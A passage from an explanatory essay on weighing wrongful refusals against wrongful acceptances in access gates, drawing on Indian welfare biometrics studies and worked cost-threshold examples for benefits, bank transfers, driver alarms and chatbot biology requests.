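- the number of refusals that reviewers examined, the share they overturned and how long people waited
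- the share of blocked cases that were genuine, based on a random sample, with the size of the sample and how the operator chose it
- the estimated rate of false acceptance over the same period
- the lockout and false acceptance rates for each group it can measure, with the number of people and a 95% interval, and a list of groups too small to measure
- the vendor and version of the software, so that researchers can look for people who fail at several services

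The operator can publish these totals without revealing its threshold or the signs of fraud it looks for. If naming the vendor would help attackers, the operator could give that detail to a regulator in confidence.

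## Weighing the harm a gate prevents against the harm it does

An operator that knows both of its gate's error rates still has to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept in order to prevent one fraud, crash or attack. Security engineers, safety engineers, welfare economists and disability scholars answer this differently, partly because they have different victims in mind.

### Four ideas of a safe default

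Security engineers treat refusing access as the safe default. "Fail-safe defaults", one of eight design principles Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is that a system should let people in only when it has a reason to, instead of letting in everyone it has no reason to exclude. They argue for this partly because it makes mistakes easier to discover. A mistake in a rule that grants permission will usually keep out somebody who should get in, and that person will complain, whereas nobody may notice when a mistake in a list of forbidden cases lets in somebody who should stay out.

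This holds in an office, where an employee who can't open a file phones the IT department, but less well when the refused person has nobody to phone. If a fingerprint reader rejects an elderly widow at a ration shop, the record may show only that she did not collect her rice.

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control systems for machines and industrial plants. Its practitioners first list the hazards, then look for a state that avoids them. The main international standard, IEC 61508, recognises that some equipment, such as an aircraft in flight, is safe only while something keeps controlling it. On this view, neither refusing nor allowing is safe in itself. A designer who applied the method to food rations would have to list both hunger and theft as hazards.

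Welfare economists weigh errors of exclusion, where an eligible person gets nothing, against errors of inclusion, where an ineligible person gets money or food. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs*, suggest asking three questions before a government makes an identity check compulsory: whether the programme has a problem the check can solve, how serious the risk of exclusion is, and what fallbacks exist.

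Governments can easily misjudge the harm a gate prevents. A fingerprint check can expose a "ghost", an invented person in whose name an official collects benefits. But it can't stop a shopkeeper from scanning a customer's finger for 20 kilograms of rice and handing over 15, or correct a list that wrongly classes a rich family as poor. Sometimes a wrong recipient does little harm, as when an ineligible person takes a spare seat in an adult education class.

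Many disability scholars object to weighing these harms at all, because the weighing relies on averages. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, tested software meant to guide vehicles through an intersection. It would have driven a vehicle into a friend of hers who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. After developers trained the software on more wheelchairs, it made the same decision with greater confidence, presumably because most wheelchairs move the other way.

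Adding up the harms does not answer that objection, because the total is about the same whether 10,000 people each lose a minute or one person loses a week. Treviranus advises designing for people at the edges, but an impostor may also be able to use whatever route the operator opens for an unusual customer.

### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

The best field evidence on this trade-off comes from India's Public Distribution System, which supplies about 800 million people with subsidised grain through local shops. In 2016 and 2017 the eastern state of Jharkhand began requiring customers to scan a fingerprint before collecting their ration. A device in the shop checked the scan online against Aadhaar, the national identity database, which links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph.

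Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, used a lottery to choose which areas introduced the identity check first. Of 132 administrative blocks, 87 introduced it early and 45 kept the old system until May 2017. The researchers compared the two groups using household surveys in early 2017. A 2020 working paper puts the number of beneficiaries covered at 15 million.

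The study's main measure was leakage, the gap between the grain the state sent to shops and the grain households received. The fingerprint check did not reduce it. The average household's cost of collecting its ration rose slightly. Households that had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits, and they tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than other households.

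A likely reason for the lack of benefit is that the check targeted fake ration cards, which were rare. Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply by Drèze and colleagues, who had surveyed the same system, points out that at most 3% of cards were fake. About 20% of the grain still went missing in the blocks without the check. Dealers took it by giving people less than their full ration or by recording sales that never happened, and a fingerprint check does not prevent the first.

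The state also cancelled ration cards that were not linked to an Aadhaar number. At different times it gave totals between 300,000 and 1.16 million. It called the cards fake, but Muralidharan and colleagues found in a survey that most belonged to real households. One of the cancelled cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

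### What happened when the records began to count

In July 2017 Jharkhand started a second phase, called reconciliation. Until then a shop's monthly delivery had depended on how many ration cards it served. Now the state used the fingerprint records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and reduced the next delivery by that amount.

According to the records, the average dealer in the blocks that had switched early was holding more than 7.7 tonnes, about a month's supply, but many dealers had already disposed of some or all of it. Deliveries to these blocks fell by about 38%. The dealers made up part of the shortfall from their remaining stocks and passed the rest on to their customers. In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people there, 13% of all beneficiaries, received nothing. After complaints from dealers and customers, the state dropped the policy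 within four months. It tried again in August 2018, after the study had ended.

Leakage fell during those months, but for every 100 rupees' worth of grain that the state held back, households received 49 rupees' worth less and dealers lost the other 51. If a dealer's illicit income is given no value, the policy did more good than harm only if a rupee of food for a poor household is worth less than about two rupees in the state's budget. Most people who favour food subsidies at all would probably value it more highly than that. This calculation also leaves out how unevenly the losses fell.

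Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that the reforms reduced corruption but substantially harmed legitimate beneficiaries, 1.5 to 2 million of whom lost access at some point. Drèze and colleagues dispute the emphasis, arguing that the state temporarily recovered grain that dealers had stolen earlier rather than achieving a lasting drop in theft. They add that this part of the evidence is not experimental, because reconciliation began in all the blocks at once.

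The two teams also disagree about whether a better-run version would have worked. The 45 late blocks had used fingerprints for only two months when reconciliation began, so their dealers had much smaller stocks on record and the disruption there was milder. Muralidharan and colleagues extrapolated from this difference and concluded that a "clean slate", in which the state wrote off old stocks and counted only new deliveries, might have cut leakage without hurting customers. Ideas for India calls this very speculative because it relies on noisy data, and the critics are right that nobody has shown that a clean slate would work. It is still worth testing somewhere, because a dealer who can't account for old grain has an obvious motive to take it out of this month's rations.

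Drèze and colleagues also describe how reconciliation removed a fallback that no official had designed. Before it, a dealer could give rice to a widow whose worn fingerprints would not scan, because the missing record did not affect his supply. Afterwards, giving her rice would reduce his next delivery. The scanner was no less accurate than before, but the dealer now had a much stronger reason not to make up for its errors.

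### Why the Smartcards trial went better

The same three economists had earlier found much better results in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) describes their trial, which covered two programmes, one that guarantees paid work to rural households and one that provides pensions to people who are old, widowed or disabled. Recipients got a card that stored their fingerprints. To collect money, they put the card into a device in their village and scanned the finger it specified.

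A lottery assigned 112 subdistricts to receive the cards first and 45 to wait about two years. The areas in the study had a rural population of about 19 million. The table compares the early group with the control group in 2012.

| Outcome | Effect of Smartcards |
|---|---|
| Household earnings from the work scheme | up 24%, with no change in government spending |
| Leakage from the work scheme | down 12.7 points, or 41% |
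| Leakage from pensions | down 2.8 points, or 47% |
| Wait for wages after finishing work | 5.8 to 10 days shorter |
| Time spent collecting each payment | 22 minutes less |
| Households that got work under the scheme | up 7.1 points, from 42% |

The last result is surprising because one might expect a stricter check to reduce access. Officials had been claiming wages in the names of real villagers who had done no work and knew nothing about the claims. Once collecting the money required the villager's fingerprint, the officials' best option was apparently to provide some actual work. The estimated fall in leakage from the work scheme was worth $38.5 million a year, and the new payment system cost $4 million.

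The trial found no sign that poor or vulnerable people lost out. At each percentile, households in the early group did at least as well as those in the control group. That is reassuring about the poor in general but can't rule out individual losses, because one person could drop to the bottom while another moved up to take their place. Similarly, about nine in ten recipients said they preferred the new system, but the question went only to those who had received payments through it.

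Both states used fingerprints, so the technology alone can't explain the difference.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Main kind of theft | Claims for work that nobody did | Short rations and invented sales |
| What the scan had to match | A record on the person's own card | An online database |
| Someone with no card or linked ID | Paid by hand against a list | Supposed to use a code sent by phone |
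| Place of payment | Moved into the village, with new local staff | The same ration shop |
| Where the recovered money went | To workers and pensioners | To the state, through smaller deliveries |

The third row probably matters most to people whom a scanner fails. After two years, only about half of payments in the early group went through the cards, and the other recipients could still get cash. In Jharkhand, few people had a working phone with the right number linked to their Aadhaar record, so the official fallback was often useless.

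Leakage fell by two-fifths even though the scheme kept a manual route for payments without a fingerprint. Thieves could have used that route to keep claiming for ghost beneficiaries, who don't enrol, so there was reason to fear it would ruin the scheme. The reduction may not last once officials have had longer to learn the system's weaknesses. The state had also been aiming for full coverage, so the manual route was open partly because progress was slow. Still, the result shows that a gate can stop a lot of theft without refusing everyone it can't verify.

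Payments became faster for everyone in villages that had switched, including people without cards, probably because of the new local staff rather than the fingerprint checks. Theft fell only for people with cards. This comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that a government could have made payments faster without any gate.

### Face checks for pregnant women's rations

India has since added a face check to another food programme. Since 1 July 2025, pregnant women and nursing mothers have had to pass it to collect take-home rations from anganwadi centres (local childcare and nutrition centres), according to Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion*. The Week's *'Preach Inclusion Practice Exclusion dream' Cong slams govt over WCD's face authentication* (2025) reported that new recipients also needed a face check to register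 from 1 August. For children up to age six, the app checks a parent's or guardian's face.

A recipient first enrols with a one-time password, sent to the phone linked to their Aadhaar number, and a match with their Aadhaar photograph. The centre's worker can then match the person's face each month, with or without an internet connection, according to News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*. The government does this to remove duplicate and invented recipients.

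By June 2026 the ministry had matched 97.87% of 43.7 million eligible recipients, which left 932,322 people unmatched. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that when two members of parliament asked how many people had received their food late or not at all because of the checks, the ministry replied with the match rate. That rate varied by state, from 99.94% in Karnataka to 74.99% in Arunachal Pradesh, more likely because of differences in phones, networks and administration than differences in faces.

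The match rate may overstate the programme's performance. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 15 anganwadi workers in three states. Workers said that supervisors pressed them to show 100% completion and often told them to remove people who repeatedly failed and enrol others who could pass. Suppose 100 of a district's 1,000 recipients can't pass, giving a match rate of 90%. If workers delete 80 of those 100, the rate rises to 97.8% with no additional matches.

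Nobody has published how often this happens. The official number of eligible recipients fell from 49.1 million in August 2025 to 43.7 million in June 2026. Deletions could explain some of that drop, but so could fewer births, a clean-up of duplicate records or a change in who counts as active.

Rizwan's headline figure is also uncertain. The article says that nearly half of eligible people had been "locked out" by the end of 2025, because only 27.9 million had received rations through face recognition. Both this article and Deccan Herald's *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of take home ration scheme* give that count as 52.7% of those eligible, but 27.9 million is 59% of the 47.3 million people they describe as eligible. Some people missing from the count may also have received food without a scan, or attended one of the centres in Jharkhand that had no food for two months.

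The interviews are stronger evidence about how the gate fails. A 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand could not match a photograph taken when she was 18, and her husband, who worked in Delhi, had the phone that would have received her password. Another woman was nine months pregnant and anaemic when Rizwan met her, and had gone four months without rations. She had travelled twice to a government office to update her photograph, but the server was down both times. Even an updated photograph might have stopped matching, since her face could change again after the birth.

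In February 2026 the ministry began letting pregnant and nursing women register with other documents, such as a voter card or bank passbook, if a supervisor approves. Women who can't reach the centre can also nominate someone to collect for them. Both fallbacks are sensible, but the ministry added the first one seven months after the rule, when most of a pregnancy would have passed.

The ministry has not published how much fraud it has prevented or any test of the software on pregnant women. So the harm is documented but uncounted, and nobody outside the ministry can tell whether there is a benefit to weigh against it.

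Cooking gas subsidies are a more promising use of biometric authentication. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) reported that India would require it for subsidised refills from 1 October 2026. In that programme, invented accounts were the main source of diversion to the black market, and an earlier study that Muralidharan and colleagues cite found that authenticated transfers cut the diversion by 15 to 19%. But a government can find invented accounts by checking each one once, or every few years, so this result doesn't by itself justify a scan for every refill.

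### Whose costs count

The cost formula quantifies the disagreement. It sets the risk threshold for refusal at the harm from a false rejection divided by the combined harm from both errors. Suppose a false acceptance does 100 units of harm and a false rejection does the operator 1 unit, through a lost sale or an extra phone call. The operator should then refuse anyone whose risk is above 1/101, or about 1%. If the formula instead counts the refused person's harm, say 20 units, the threshold rises to 20/120, or about 17%.

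A customer with a 10% risk fails the first threshold but passes the second, although both calculations use the same software, customer and risk estimate.

The next table counts both the operator's cost and the refused person's, then varies one thing at a time.

| Situation | Cost of false acceptance | Cost of false rejection | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's costs alone | 100 | 1 | 1% |
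| Refused person loses 20 | 100 | 21 | 17% |
| The person can easily go elsewhere and loses 2 | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| The loss is lasting and comes to 200 | 100 | 201 | 67% |
| The person loses 20, but a wrongful pass also harms strangers | 10,000 | 21 | 0.2% |

Refusing someone does less harm when they have a good alternative, so a shop can be stricter than the only benefits office in the district. It also matters whether the harm the gate prevents and the harm it does can be reversed. An agency can repay a missed benefit in full, but it can't replace the meals that a pregnant woman missed. In the last row, counting the harm to everybody makes the gate stricter, as it would for an operator that currently passes its fraud losses on to somebody else.

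Repeated refusals complicate the formula because the harm often grows faster than the number of refusals. A family may be able to borrow food after one missed ration but not after six. If the first refusal does the family 20 units of harm and the sixth does 100, the threshold should rise from about 17% to 50% (leaving out the operator's small cost). Many operators instead grow more suspicious with each failure, which makes sense only if genuine people fail mostly by chance.

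An average loss of about 20 can also come from two very different groups. Suppose 95% of wrongly refused people lose 1 and the other 5% lose 400, because they have no other bank or no other food. The average loss is about 21, and with the operator's cost included, the right threshold is 18%. If the operator builds a fallback that cuts the second group's loss to 20, the average falls to about 2 and the right threshold falls to 3%.

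So a good fallback can justify a stricter gate. This approach partly answers Treviranus's objection, because it starts with the people the gate serves worst instead of loosening the check a little for everyone. But the operator also has to count the cost of running the fallback and the harm done by impostors who get through it.

An operator has little reason to do any of this while other people bear the losses. If a rule made the operator pay 20 to each person it wrongly refused, once that person had proved who they were, it would choose the 17% threshold out of self-interest. The operator would also have a reason to make proof difficult, so an outsider would have to judge disputes.

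### Between open and closed

The formula so far assumes that a gate can only allow or refuse. Suppose it can also limit what a doubtful person may do, in a way that prevents 90% of the harm from a false acceptance and costs a genuine person 2. With the earlier costs of 100 and 21, and p as the probability of harm, the expected costs are:

- allow: 100p
- limit: 10p + 2(1 − p)
- refuse: 21(1 − p)

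Allowing full access does the least expected harm when a person's risk is below about 2%, and refusing does the least when it is above about 66%. Everyone in between should get limited access. Without limited access as an option, the gate would have refused everyone above 17% and given full access to people with a risk of 10%, so limited access protects the operator as well as the customers.

Designers have several such options, and each depends on a condition that some gates don't meet.

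| Design | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The person can check the warning and wants to avoid the harm | The person intends the harm, or has learned to ignore alarms |
| Limit | Harm grows with the size of the transaction | An attacker can split a big transaction into small ones |
| Delay | Somebody uses the time to investigate | The person can't wait, or nobody investigates |
| Grant provisional access | The operator can undo it later | The money or information is gone for good |
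| Calibrate to the person | The operator has a trustworthy earlier record | It is a first visit, or the record comes from a bad day |
| Route to a human | Cases are few and the reviewer has better evidence | Cases arrive in a flood, or the reviewer defers to the software |

The designs work better together. A delay gives a reviewer time, and a limit reduces the harm from a mistaken provisional approval. The manual payments in Andhra Pradesh combined a human decision with a paper record that auditors could check afterwards. Without that record, the payments would have been much easier to abuse.

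These intermediate measures can also become refusals in practice. A three-day delay becomes a freeze if staff keep renewing it, and a provisional account is of little use to a tenant if its limit is too low to pay the rent. An operator should therefore measure how long people remain between approval and refusal, and count anyone who never leaves that state as locked out.

### A drowsy-driver alarm

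For drowsiness, a warning is usually the right design. A driver who hears the alarm can immediately tell, at least roughly, whether they are struggling to stay awake, and has a strong reason to avoid a crash. A false alarm briefly irritates the driver, while missed drowsiness can kill people inside and outside the car, so the alarm should sound even when the probability of drowsiness is fairly low.

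A drowsiness alarm shouldn't sound at every slight doubt. If a driver with narrow eyes gets 20 false alarms in a trip and stops listening, a real alarm may not wake them. False alarms therefore also make this driver less safe, which the simple formula leaves out. Calibrating the alarm to the driver's own eyes would reduce false alarms, provided the car has a baseline recorded while the driver was awake.

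Stopping a moving car is rarely a safe default, because a car that halts in the fast lane is a hazard to everyone. Refusing to start a parked car is safer for other road users but can strand a sober, alert person at night or during a medical emergency. The case for refusing to start is weak until carmakers can show very low error rates for individual drivers, because the software may misread the same face every morning.

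Automated lane-keeping should fail closed. If the car can't detect whether the driver is available to take over, it should turn the feature off, even if this happens to some drivers more than others, because they lose a convenience and can still drive home. A breath-alcohol interlock should also fail closed for drivers whom a court has ordered to use one, because they pose a much higher risk than ordinary drivers and the court has considered each case individually. A driver whose lungs are too weak for the device still needs another way to prove sobriety.

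### A benefit payment

Suppose an agency flags a claim worth £100 a week, estimates the risk of fraud at 30% and needs four weeks to investigate. If it keeps paying, its expected loss is 30% of £400, or £120. If it stops, there is a 70% chance that it leaves an honest household without £400 for a month. Even if the agency later repays every pound, and a month without the money does only half as much harm as losing it for good, the expected harm is 70% of £200, or £140. On those assumptions, the agency should keep paying unless the risk of fraud is above one in three.

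It should also limit the damage while it checks, for example by refusing to pay arrears or to change the bank account. At a ration shop, the dealer could hand over the food after a failed scan, take a fingerprint on paper and record the failure. Inspectors could then visit shops where an unusual number of scans fail, so the scans would still help detect theft without denying food to hungry customers when the gate makes a mistake.

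By contrast, holding the main payment is right when a new claim appears to use a stolen identity, especially if hundreds of similar claims arrive on the same day. The agency has no history of paying a real person on the claim, and organised thieves move the money so quickly that little of it is recovered. These reasons justify the hold even though people with thin records will suffer more of the wrongful ones. A small emergency payment, available in person, would keep most genuine claimants fed at a modest cost in fraud. If the agency can't offer that payment or review the claims within days, holding them is much harder to justify.

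### A bank transfer

A transfer is hard to reverse, but the customer can often wait. Suppose a bank sees a £5,000 payment to a new recipient and puts the risk of a scam at 10%. Sending the payment has an expected loss of £500. If a day's delay costs an honest customer £20 in inconvenience, the expected cost of waiting is £18, so the bank should hold the payment and contact the customer.

If the customer is about to lose a house because the deposit is late, the delay might cost £2,000, and its expected cost of £1,800 is well above £500. The bank needs to know how urgent the payment is, but scammers also tell their victims to say it is urgent. Staff who can phone the solicitor on an independently known number can resolve this better than a stricter score can.

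The bank should also block as little as possible. If it doubts one payment, it can stop that payment, but the doubt seldom justifies freezing the customer's wages, rent and card. Closing the whole account for a few hours is right if someone seems to have taken it over and is emptying it, because the loss grows every minute and may be permanent. The customer then needs a quick way back in that doesn't rely on the stolen phone, and a branch or a known relative's number may help more than another selfie.

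### A chatbot request about dangerous biology

The two harms differ most when someone asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen more contagious. A wrongful answer could contribute to the deaths of people who never used the service, and the company can't take the information back. A wrongful refusal typically delays a student or scientist, who may have textbooks, colleagues and a supervisor to turn to. If the first harm is ten million times as large as the second, then under the formula the chatbot should refuse even when the risk is one in ten million.

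No filter can measure a risk that small. If a company applied that threshold to every question that sounds biological, the chatbot would refuse questions about vaccines, food poisoning and homework. A better rule is to refuse a narrow set of subjects no matter who asks, such as detailed steps for producing or enhancing a dangerous agent, and to judge other biology questions by an ordinary standard.

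Most of the intermediate designs fail for that narrow set. A warning does not deter someone who intends harm, revoking provisional access is useless once the person has read the answer, and an attacker can split one request into many innocent-looking ones. Human reviewers can't read every message in time, but they can decide in advance which laboratories and researchers get wider access.

Advance approval will exclude some people with good reasons to ask. Independent scientists and those at small institutions, particularly in poorer countries, will find it harder to prove their credentials than employees of a famous university. The company should offer them another route, such as a sponsor or an interview, and count how many it turns away. But it should keep the gate closed to anyone it has not approved, because an excluded scientist's loss is real, and perhaps repeated, but much smaller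 than the harm the gate is meant to prevent.

The refusal also does not have to cover everything the person might ask next. A chatbot that won't explain how to grow a pathogen should still tell someone exposed to it what to do and whom to call, just as a biocontainment laboratory's locked doors still let the people inside get out.
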